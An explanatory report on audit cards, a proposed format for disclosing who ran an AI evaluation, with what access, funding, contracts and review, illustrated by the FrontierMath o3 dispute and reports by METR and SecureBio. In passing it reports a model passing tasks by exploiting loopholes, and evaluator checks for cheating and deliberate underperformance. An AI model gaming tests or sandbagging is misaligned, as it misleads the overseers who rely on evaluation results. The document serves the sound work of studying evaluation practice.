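# Audit Cards: Reporting the Context of AI Evaluations

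## What an audit card is and why evaluation results need context

An audit card is a structured record of the conditions under which someone tested an AI model: who ran the test, on which version of the system, by what method, with what access and resources, under what financial and contractual ties, and with what review. It can stand alone or form a section of the document that reports the results. Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed the format in *Audit Cards* (April 2025) after finding that organisations testing the most advanced AI models often publish their results without describing the conditions that produced them. A dispute over one mathematics score that began in December 2024 illustrates how much those conditions can matter.

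### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a set of test problems for comparing models) of new mathematics problems. Keeping the problems unpublished was supposed to ensure that none had appeared in any model's training data. Models from OpenAI and Google scored under 2%. A month later OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. The jump drew wide attention, and *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) describes what followed when people learned who had paid for the test.

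Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) gives the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. It has the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

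Epoch AI disclosed these facts in stages. It needed OpenAI's consent to name it as a sponsor, and although it asked before the November announcement, it received consent only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. It then updated its paper and announced the partnership, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January, after a contractor complained on the web forum LessWrong that the mathematicians writing the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Even under the contract, as Epoch AI conceded, it could have told contributors from the start that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them never heard this.

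The score stayed at 25%, but what readers could conclude from it changed. In December it seemed to measure how well o3 solved problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. By late January readers knew that OpenAI had run the test itself, owned the problems and had most of the answers. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but that this was only a verbal agreement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, told Meyer's colleague that the presentation had been "manipulative and disgraceful". *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of research on mathematical reasoning in language models, lists the o3 result as "somewhat controversial" for the same reason.

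The economist Paul Romer went further in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, arguing that the 50 held-back problems protected nothing, because OpenAI would receive their statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them. This argument is hard to answer. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI independently assess o3. He was at least partly wrong, because Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported a score of about 10%.

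The drop from 25% to 10% does not prove that OpenAI cheated to get the first figure. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version. According to BusinessGhana, that version used more computing power than the model the company later sold, and OpenAI's chief research officer had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings" at the launch, meaning that o3 spent a great deal of computation on each answer. The problems differed too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 180 problems in the set OpenAI may have used and 290 in Epoch AI's own. It adds that OpenAI may have had a stronger scaffold, the software around a model that supplies it with tools and manages its attempts. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gap each difference explains. The April test also does not settle Romer's worry, because Epoch AI drew largely on problems that OpenAI already held. None of these accounts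 contains evidence that OpenAI trained on those problems. An audit card published in December 2024 would not have settled whether it did, but it would have made readers aware of the question.

Epoch AI now states on its results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. A more recent result also came with much of the context that o3's lacked. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that solved 23 of 48 problems in the hardest tier, or 48%. It explains that Epoch AI's staff entered the problems, that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's working, and that the system could use unlimited text and model calls, whereas most FrontierMath runs have a cap. These details help readers judge which other scores are comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in that tier and removed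 another 7, so the score is for an edition of the benchmark that Epoch AI has replaced.

### What the terms mean

An evaluation is a test of an AI model or of a system built around one. Evaluations include benchmarks; red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave; and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task.

Staufer and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic evaluation by an organisation, as opposed to an individual's ad hoc testing. The term covers tests of the model itself, but not audits of a company's governance or of a product built on the model. It includes tests before and after release, and a developer's tests of its own model, so OpenAI's run of o3 on FrontierMath would qualify. Unlike in accounting, the word "audit" in this literature therefore doesn't imply that an outsider did the work, which is one reason a card has to begin by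 identifying the auditors.

A third-party evaluator is an auditor outside the company that built the model, but it can still have ties to that company. Epoch AI was a third-party evaluator when it tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and OpenAI had paid it to build the test.

An evaluation report is any document that gives the results of an evaluation. This includes public papers, the safety sections of a system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model) and private reports that a third-party evaluator writes for a client. Staufer and colleagues divide evaluation into designing the evaluation, running it and publishing the results, and their proposal concerns the last step.

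An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and follow its internal workings. Grey-box access covers arrangements in between. A clean result is less reassuring when the auditor had only black-box access, because the audit may have missed a flaw that inspecting the internals would have revealed. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Audit Cards*, had argued in a 2024 paper with other colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

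### Where the proposal came from

Leon Staufer of the Technical University of Munich and Mick Yang of the University of Pennsylvania contributed equally to the paper and wrote it with Anka Reuel of Stanford and Casper of MIT. The work came out of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), an AI safety research training programme that paid Staufer and Yang stipends. The four researchers surveyed 25 earlier papers to decide what a card should contain, scored 20 published evaluation reports against the resulting template, checked 21 governance frameworks for reporting rules, and interviewed ten experts.

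Audit cards document AI evaluations, much as earlier formats document datasets and models. Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets to record where a dataset comes from and what it is suitable for. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which do the same for trained models.

### The argument for reporting context

The case for audit cards starts with how much AI governance now relies on audits. Laws such as the EU's AI Act, voluntary standards and AI companies' safety policies all call for assessments of models. Staufer and colleagues write that regulators and companies hope audits will find risks, give developers a reason to behave more responsibly, and bring more people into decisions about releasing a system. People who base decisions on audit results need to know what those results mean.

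Evaluation results depend on more than technique. People choose what to test, what counts as a good answer, how long to spend and when to stop, and these choices reflect budgets, deadlines and values as much as science. Staufer and colleagues cite several AI studies in which an evaluation's outcome shifted with its framing and design. Another example comes from FrontierMath's records. When Epoch AI tested xAI's model Grok 4 on the hardest tier in July 2025, it was working to a tight schedule and the connection to xAI's servers kept failing. Instead of retrying, it sent any problem with a failed request straight to scoring, which usually meant a mark of zero. This affected 8 of the 48 problems. Grok 4 scored 2%, which a reader without this context would have attributed entirely to the model. Epoch AI disclosed these details beside the score, along with the fact that xAI had paid for the evaluation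 and that Epoch AI had signed no non-disclosure agreement.

Published figures can also change for reasons readers cannot see. Fortune (2026) compared successive versions of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its Astra model. The figure for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, was 87.8% in the early afternoon, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. Astra's own score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in the draft that journalists received to 99.99% in the live version. OpenAI called such adjustments a normal part of checking. The benchmark's creators had themselves measured 99.9%, but only with a particularly powerful set-up. None of this points to bad faith, but the set-up is the kind of detail that people leave out when they repeat a score.

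A developer also has an incentive to seek a favourable audit, because it can then release its model sooner, reassure customers and answer regulators. It may look for an auditor likely to approve, which accountants call "opinion shopping", or publish only the findings that suit it. Staufer and colleagues draw on other industries for evidence that companies do this. They cite Kimberly Krawiec on companies whose compliance programmes are largely cosmetic, Tong Lu on opinion shopping in financial auditing, and Christopher Marquis and colleagues on firms that disclose their environmental record selectively. On AI itself, they cite work that raises concerns about auditors' independence but does not document a pattern of manipulation.

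Outside scrutiny before release looks weaker in AI than in financial auditing. A company whose accounts must pass an audit can shop for an auditor but cannot refuse to have one, whereas an AI developer can often refuse outsiders any access before release. AI looks better in this respect once a model is on sale, because anybody can buy access and run a test, as Epoch AI did with o3, so a company that exaggerates runs some risk of exposure. That check works for public benchmarks and ordinary queries, but it does little for tests that need white-box access or a version of the model without its safeguards, and those include some of the tests that matter most for safety.

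Staufer and colleagues conclude from these steps that even a technically sound evaluation can mislead when it is reported selectively or unclearly. This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a developer commissions five sound studies and publishes only the three with reassuring results. Every published number is correct, but readers still get a false picture. Better test design would not help, because the problem is that readers don't know how the published studies were chosen. Staufer and colleagues therefore propose making certain disclosures routine, much as scientific journals ask authors to declare conflicts of interest, so that readers can see when information is missing.

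### What the interviewed experts said

To find out why reports look as they do, Staufer and colleagues held ten half-hour interviews with people who design, run, write up or study evaluations. They used eight, leaving out two that were off the record and whose attributions they could not confirm before publication. Of the eight interviewees, four worked for third-party evaluators, one developed evaluations at a company building large models, one worked in government, and two were policy researchers.

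Three of them said that people in the field judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their past work. This works in a small community whose members know one another, but the authors expect it to work less well as the market grows. Two pointed out that developers give third-party evaluators access to unreleased models voluntarily. That leaves evaluators little leverage if they want to publish the terms of their engagement, and the FrontierMath contract shows that a client can delay disclosure even when the contractor asks for it.

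Three interviewees described a tension between thorough evaluation and commercial pressure to release quickly, and four said evaluators would welcome guidance on how long an audit should take. The interviewee from the model developer added that resources, including time, are hard to measure when the work is chaotic. The same person explained that reports include so little about how evaluators were selected and trained because authors run short of time or believe the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

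Two interviewees said that policymakers have little time and limited technical background, so they read the reports only at a high level. Staufer and colleagues infer that the reports are currently more useful to other evaluators than to policymakers, mainly because they help evaluators reproduce tests and draw out a model's full abilities.

The eight short interviews support some of these points better than others. Anyone can confirm from the rules of the time that access was voluntary. The reliance on reputation is plausible, and three people reported it independently. The explanation for missing context comes from only one person and is best treated as a hypothesis. The remark about policymakers came from a policy researcher and from someone who supports operations at an evaluator. The paper does not attribute it to the one interviewee who makes policy in government.

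The interview questions also shaped the answers. The interview guide included telling report writers that the authors had found assumptions, auditors' backgrounds and similar items missing from published reports, then asking them why. Their replies can suggest reasons for the omissions but cannot independently confirm that the omissions are common. That claim has to rest on the authors' scoring of the 20 reports. Another question in the guide, for people who oversee evaluations, was how easily they could mislead when communicating results. The paper reports no answers to this question, although it bears on the weakest step in the argument, which draws on other industries.

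## How to fill in an audit card

An audit card has six headings, which Staufer and colleagues call features: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they evaluated it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and review and communication. The card's author also gives justifications, assumptions and limitations under each heading, which the paper calls principles.

### The literature behind the template

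Staufer and colleagues searched for papers on AI auditing, evaluation and reporting, and found only eight whose titles looked relevant. They widened the search to neighbouring fields, such as transparency and the social side of technical design, which brought the total to 25 papers. From these they drew 24 aspects of an audit that evaluators might report, such as the computing power available and whether a feedback channel exists. For each aspect, they gave a paper a 2 if the aspect was a central argument, a 1 if it was a minor one and a 0 if the paper did not mention it. Over four rounds of revision, with advice from experts, they sorted the 24 aspects into the three principles and six features.

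The 25 papers support some parts of the template more than others. Reporting assumptions is a central argument in 23 of them, and describing the method in 17. Auditors' access is central in only 10, and integrity, which covers payment, contracts and conflicts of interest, in only 8. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Each feature's score appears to be the highest among its aspects, so a feature with four aspects, such as auditor identity, had more chances to reach 2 than access or integrity, which have two each. The counts also measure how much attention researchers have given a subject, not how much it matters to a reader. Integrity has a low count, for example, but the FrontierMath dispute was mostly about it.

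### The six features

The checklist in the paper has about 70 questions, with the most important first in each group. It is meant as a flexible guide, and not every question is expected to suit every evaluation.

Under "who", an author should start with the auditors' relevant expertise and their experience of testing similar systems. Expertise matters especially in red-teaming. If a team reports that it could not get a model to help with a cyberattack, readers need to know whether the team included skilled attackers. Otherwise they can't tell whether the result reflects the model's behavior or the testers' lack of skill. The auditors' social background matters more in user studies, because it can affect how they interpret people's interactions with a model. An author can protect individuals' privacy by describing the team as a whole.

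Under "what", auditors first state the exact version of the system, the parts they left out, and the harms they had in mind. For example, when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it said it was assessing whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR added that it had not checked whether Anthropic complied with its own safety thresholds, or whether the model had any particular alignment properties. Without that statement, a reader might take a report about the model's capabilities (what it can do) as reassurance about its propensities (how it tends to behave).

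A biosecurity case shows why the version matters. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) described testing an early variant of OpenAI's model with the external biological filters switched off. This variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio gave the dates it received access and new configurations, so readers can match each finding to its stage. Reporting only the first result, or only the second, would have misled readers about how the model's own safeguards had developed.

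"What" also covers obsolescence criteria, the changes after which an evaluation no longer applies. These could include further training, a new component or a new use. Staufer and colleagues consider such criteria particularly important for benchmarks, because models' capabilities change quickly while old scores stay in circulation.

Under "how", an author should explain the method, why it measures the capability in question, and how to read the score. For example, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given level of reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting loopholes, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR counted only legitimate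 successes. Either number would mislead a reader who did not know how METR had treated cheating.

Benchmark scores need the most explanation. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. Tests of propensity often rely on a stand-in for the behaviour of interest, so the author has to argue that the stand-in is a good one.

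Under access and resources, an author should mainly report whether the auditors had black-box, grey-box or white-box access, which documents they received, and how much computing power and time they had. Without these details, readers may mistake a short search for a thorough one. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Access matters most in red-teaming, where findings can differ dramatically between black-box and white-box access. An author should also report whether the model's safeguards were on. METR (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, listing access to the final model, to a "railfree" version and to the model's raw reasoning.

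The integrity part of the card starts with how the auditors were chosen, what ties they have to the developer, and how the developer pays them. Conflicts of interest matter in every kind of evaluation, including a company's tests of its own model. For outside auditors, the contract also matters, especially any non-disclosure agreement. METR opened its GPT-5.6 Sol summary by stating that it had worked under such an agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A reader who didn't know this could assume that METR had no criticisms beyond those it published.

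The last heading, review and communication, covers who checked the work, their relationship to the auditors and the developer, and how an outsider can send a correction. It also covers who received which findings, whether the report defines its terms, and whether a non-specialist could follow the summary. If the author writes only that the report "was reviewed", a reader may assume that an independent expert examined the methods, when the developer may only have checked for confidential material. Recording who received which findings matters most in security work, where the public, the developer and the government may each get a different version.

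### The three principles under each heading

A justification is the reason for a choice. An assumption is something that must be true for the result to mean what it seems to mean. A limitation is a known constraint on what the auditors can claim. Staufer and colleagues apply all three to the entire audit, so they should appear throughout the card, not just in a paragraph at the end. The table includes them throughout for an imaginary audit in which a security firm tests, before a model's release, whether it can help someone break into a company's network.

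| Feature | Justification | Assumption | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The task calls for professional penetration testers | The testers are about as skilled as a serious attacker | Nobody on the team has attacked industrial systems |
| What | The release candidate is the closest version to the product | The developer will make only small changes before launch | The team did not test the product's account bans |
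| How | A simulated network lets the team attack without harming anyone | Success there predicts success on real networks | The simulation has no human defenders |
| Access and resources | Most attackers would reach the model through the same interface | Attackers will not obtain the model's weights | Ten days left no time to try further training |
| Integrity | The developer chose the firm for its record in similar work | Hope of repeat business did not soften the findings | The developer had to approve the text |
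| Review and communication | An outside expert checked the scoring, where mistakes were most likely | The expert's sample of transcripts was typical | The expert did not see the redacted findings |

Assumptions are the hardest of the three to write down. Auditors usually know what they lacked time to do, but they can easily overlook a belief that everyone on the team shares.

### A worked card: METR on Claude Mythos 5.2

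On 9 November 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR wanted to know how capable the model was at AI research and development (R&D). The card below uses only the opening of the summary (the note on independence and the first conclusions), which is about as much as a busy policymaker might read. "Absent" means absent from the opening. METR may still answer the question in a footnote, a later section or another document.

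| Feature | Stated | Partly stated | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | METR did the evaluation | None | Which staff did the work, and their expertise |
| What | The model's AI R&D capabilities, as METR saw them on 23 September | The version: a snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early" in another report | How the snapshot differs from the released model; obsolescence criteria |
| How | The main evidence: a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a questionnaire and an interview | The result on the task: "strong performance", with no score | Why the task is a good measure of research ability |
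| Access and resources | Access through an API, the interface that lets software query a model | "Some information" from Anthropic | Length of access; computing budget; whether safeguards were on |
| Integrity | METR worked under an unpaid agreement; Anthropic could edit the text | The agreement's purpose, but few of its terms | Why METR did the work; any other ties to Anthropic |
| Review and communication | Anthropic reviewed METR's draft; METR approved the final text | None | Any reviewer independent of both; how to send corrections |

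METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with verifiable results. A reader who has seen only the opening can apply this conclusion to the snapshot, but not confidently to the model that Anthropic released. The missing obsolescence criteria matter less than usual because METR directs readers to a more recent assessment that uses much more internal information.

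METR also thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI R&D, though it was uncertain. The gaps under access weaken this conclusion more than they weaken the comparison with Fable 5.1, because more time or better tools might have improved a poor result, while a longer test wouldn't undo a success in a short one. A reader who doesn't know how long METR had or how much computing power it used can't judge how far to trust the negative finding.

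A reader also can't tell whether Anthropic's edits changed anything of substance, though METR's approval of the final text is some reassurance. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave more reassurance in a few sentences of their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They reported that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, that it redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions. They also explained that the review was fairly lightweight and that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

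Other gaps would be just as easy to fill, as METR's own publications show. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) reported that it had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. It also said that it based its assessment mainly on background information and what Anthropic had told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and supplemented this with a few tests of its own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) names all eleven contributors to a METR update on several public models. Without such a list, many readers would still trust METR, but only because of its reputation.

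### Where to put the card, and how fixed to make it

If the audit card is a section of a system card, readers find the context next to the results. But a system card may cover dozens of tests by different teams with different access, and a single description of "our evaluators" would hide those differences. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of an international network of government AI institutes agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately. For a system card, that suggests one short audit card per evaluation, or a shared one that notes the exceptions. An outside auditor also has reason to publish its own copy, because the developer controls the system card. METR's summary of Mythos 5.2 appears both in Anthropic's system card and on METR's website.

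The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to call itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also agreed at a 2025 meeting in San Diego that report templates are useful, but not on how flexible they should be. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, does not settle the question. The guidance covers only automated evaluations, excludes the interpretation of results and has no section on templates.

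A fixed form makes reports easier to compare and omissions easier to notice. According to the Canadian advice from the AAIMES Network, too rigid a form can encourage gaming and limit innovation. It can also waste small teams' limited time. A reasonable compromise is to fix the six headings and leave the questions under them open, as long as authors keep every heading. An author with nothing to report can write "no outside review, because the model was due for release in four days", which is far more informative than a missing heading.

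### What to withhold

Staufer and colleagues recommend redacting answers that are confidential or unsafe to publish. They call redaction simple and well precedented, citing research on companies that redact proprietary information when they go public. They don't try to settle who should receive the unredacted card.

The AAIMES Network presumes openness but makes exceptions for three kinds of material: datasets with dangerous content, such as questions about weapons; findings from adversarial tests that would help people misuse a model; and test questions that could end up in the training data of future models. An evaluator can still explain how it built and checked a dataset, and can offer harmless invented examples in place of the real questions. It can also prepare different versions for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, which may need the full details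 to fix a flaw.

All of these exceptions protect the public or the test. Developers also withhold information to protect their business, which gives readers more reason to be wary. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It used that right and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

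Readers of that assessment know that they can't check its main conclusions against the evidence. A card should therefore mark every redaction and state who asked for it, why, and whether a conclusion depends on the missing material. Otherwise, readers would assume that they had seen everything important.

### OpenAI's disclosure list and contract terms

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluation standards require six kinds of information: the claim under test, the content of the evaluation, the system tested, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the checks on validity. All six fit under the audit card's "what", "how", and "access and resources" headings.

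OpenAI's playbook is more exact than the checklist on those subjects. Staufer and colleagues ask only generally about computing resources and scaffolding, and refer readers to other work for details of method. OpenAI asks for the number of turns, tokens and retries, the elapsed time and the cost. It also asks evaluators to report how they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked test questions and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases affected the score. Anyone writing the "how" section of a card would benefit from using this list.

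But the list does not include who the evaluators are, how the developer chose them, who paid them, what they signed or who reviewed their report. The playbook is about trustworthy third-party evaluation, yet it never mentions conflicts of interest, which the Canadian advice counts among the minimum disclosures. An evaluator could disclose everything on OpenAI's list and leave the integrity section of an audit card blank. Other standards could repeat this omission, because OpenAI wants the playbook to inform national and international standards. OpenAI has also helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will write criteria for assessing AI systems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, which announces this, summarises the playbook's disclosures and again names only technical ones.

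OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published six months before the playbook, supplies some of the missing information. It explains that outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and that OpenAI reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. It also says that OpenAI offers to pay all assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable finding, but an assessor may still worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract or early access to the next model. The document doesn't discuss that worry, and it too never mentions conflicts of interest.

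One of the contract excerpts at the end defines confidential information to include "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An assessor bound by that clause would need OpenAI's permission to report those terms on a card. OpenAI allows some disclosure, as METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol shows, but the company whose model is being tested still decides. An outside auditor that intends to publish a card should therefore agree before signing on which terms it may disclose, as METR did with Anthropic over redactions.

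## How to score an evaluation report, and what the scoring found

You can also use the audit card template to score other people's reports. Staufer and colleagues score a report on nine components: the three principles and the six features. A component gets 0 if the report has nothing on it, 1 if the information is minimal and 2 if it is comprehensive. The overall score is the average of the nine.

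These scores measure how completely an evaluation is reported, not how good it is. A report earns the full 2 points for review if it states that nobody reviewed the work and justifies this. An excellent evaluation gets 0 for access and resources if its report doesn't mention them. A high score means that readers have the information they need to judge the evaluation, though they may still judge it to be poor.

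For example, Google's paper on its Gemini 1.5 models scored 2 on four components (who the auditors were, how they tested, limitations and review) and 1 on the other five (what the auditors tested, justifications, assumptions, access and integrity). Its total of 13 points across nine components gives an average of 1.44, the highest score in the survey.

"Audit Cards: Reporting the Context of AI Evaluations" does not define where "minimal" ends and "comprehensive" begins for each component, so a scorer should decide this before reading any reports. For integrity, a scorer might give a 1 to a report that states who paid for the evaluation. A 2 might also require the reason for choosing these auditors, the contract's limits on publication, and any other ties to the developer. By that rule, the opening of METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 would get a 1, because it disclosed that the work was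 unpaid but not why METR did it.

### The survey of 20 reports

Staufer and colleagues applied the scheme to 20 reports from 2023 to 2025. Thirteen came from developers and covered models such as Llama 3, Claude 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The other seven came from the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and from the British and American government AI institutes. The results are now a historical record because developers have replaced all of these models.

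The table gives the average for each component. The paper does not compare developers with third-party evaluators, so the last two columns are calculated from its individual scores.

| Component | All 20 reports | 13 by developers | 7 by third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| Assumptions | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Limitations | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| Who | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
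| What | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| How | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Integrity | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Most reports explained what the auditors tested and roughly how. Few covered access or integrity, and none scored 2 on either. Only three reports scored above 0 on integrity, and even these mostly described contracts with the people who took the tests for human comparison, not with the auditors, so the 0.15 for integrity overstates what the reports disclosed about the auditors. No report gave explicit obsolescence criteria.

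Eighteen reports gave some justifications and limitations, but usually in general terms not tied to particular choices. Cohere's paper on its Aya model was an exception, discussing the limits of its prompting, its tools and carrying results from one language to another. OpenAI's system card for o1, by contrast, mentioned limits on what the tests covered but no substantial limits of the procedures themselves. Reports from the same company could also differ widely, with Google DeepMind's four documents scoring between 0.56 and 1.44.

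Third-party reports scored higher overall than developers' reports, averaging 0.97 against 0.80. Most of that gap comes from three Mistral and DeepSeek documents, without which the developers' average would be 0.94. However, the third-party reports scored lower on who the auditors were, and all seven scored zero on integrity. Readers value an outside evaluation largely because they assume it is independent, but these reports gave them no way to check that.

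### How far to trust the scores

Staufer and colleagues chose the 20 reports because they covered the most advanced models, and made sure to include reports by both developers and outsiders. This was a reasonable way to get a varied set, but the sample was not random, so 0.86 describes only these reports. Staufer and colleagues also do not say how many people scored each report or how often they agreed, which matters because the scale relies so much on judgement. Of the 180 individual scores, 101 are 1s, and a 1 could mean anything from a passing remark to a fairly full account. They acknowledge that their scale separates reports only to a limited degree.

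Another problem is that all nine components have equal weight. Apollo Research's report came joint third, with 1.22, despite scoring 0 for who the auditors were, for access and for integrity. A report could omit access and integrity, score 2 on everything else and reach 1.56, higher than any report in the survey. Anyone using the scheme to judge independence should look at the separate scores and ignore the average.

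Even a component score can mislead. Review and communication averaged 1.10, and 18 of the 20 reports scored above zero, although only six mentioned any form of review and only four said whether the work had gone through peer review or quality assurance before publication. The component also covers summaries, definitions and ways to send corrections, so a clearly written report could earn a point without mentioning any review. Scoring independent review separately would be better.

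The published table also has two small errors. It gives the average for assumptions as 0.56, but the individual scores average 0.60. It gives an average of 1.25 for each of the two joint reports by the British and American institutes, but their scores average 1.22. Leaving the assumptions scores for those two reports blank gives exactly 0.56 and 1.25, which would explain both errors. The overall average rounds to 0.86 either way.

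The survey's main finding holds despite these problems because it rests on scores of 0, not on the subtle difference between a 1 and a 2. Thirteen reports scored 0 on access and 17 scored 0 on integrity. To overturn the finding, a second scorer would have to find disclosures that the first had missed altogether.

### STREAM: a stricter test of one part of the card

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses the vagueness of such scores with a much narrower standard, which applies only to benchmarks that test whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written minimum for half marks and a further requirement for full marks. For example, the minimum on model versions is to state which versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether its safeguards were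 fully in place. If they tested only earlier or alternative versions, full marks also require an estimate of how the released model's capabilities differ.

Like the audit card scheme, STREAM judges the reporting, not the test, but it is stricter about what counts. Information in another document earns no credit, because readers should find the evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on every criterion, so a strong section on statistics cannot make up for a missing model version. They allow developers to withhold sensitive details without penalty if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and confirms this in the report.

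Five people tried a draft of STREAM on two model reports to check that different readers would reach similar scores, and the wording was then clarified. Twenty-three outside experts were also consulted. Some of the resulting criteria would improve an audit card, such as the requirements that developers say what results would have changed their conclusion and how long their staff had to consider the results before release. But STREAM has no criterion for who paid the evaluators, what contract they signed or what conflicts of interest they had.

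In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 8 were fully met by at least one report for some benchmark, another 8 were only partly met, and 7 were not met by any report. No report included an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

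Reporting on individual benchmarks scored lower than these combined figures. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single benchmark was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Much of the missing information would have been easy to add. For example, the number of questions or the scores of human experts can often be found in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

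An example in Audit Cards shows why such details matter. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. After OpenAI's report, SecureBio published its recommended version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but had not warned readers that an easier test might hide a difference between the models.

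Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

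The scoring was more careful than in the audit card survey. Two analysts independently scored most of the benchmarks and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object before finalising the scores. Only one analyst did the initial scoring for Gemini, because time was short. All three had also helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent test of the standard. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores.

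These results cannot show whether reporting improved after the audit card survey, because the criteria and the reports were different. But they suggest that the survey's score of 1.15 for "how" is not reassuring. A report can describe its methods well enough to score a 1 and still omit details that would change a reader's conclusions.

### Evaluation Cards: an automated survey

Scoring reports by hand is slow, which is one reason both surveys were small. Anka Reuel, who also co-wrote the audit cards paper, and her colleagues instead built software that gathers published results from leaderboards, evaluation tools and direct contributions (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, *Evaluation Cards*, 2026). The software works out when different names refer to the same model or benchmark, then attaches a description of the benchmark if one is available. A language model drafts these descriptions from sources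 such as the original paper.

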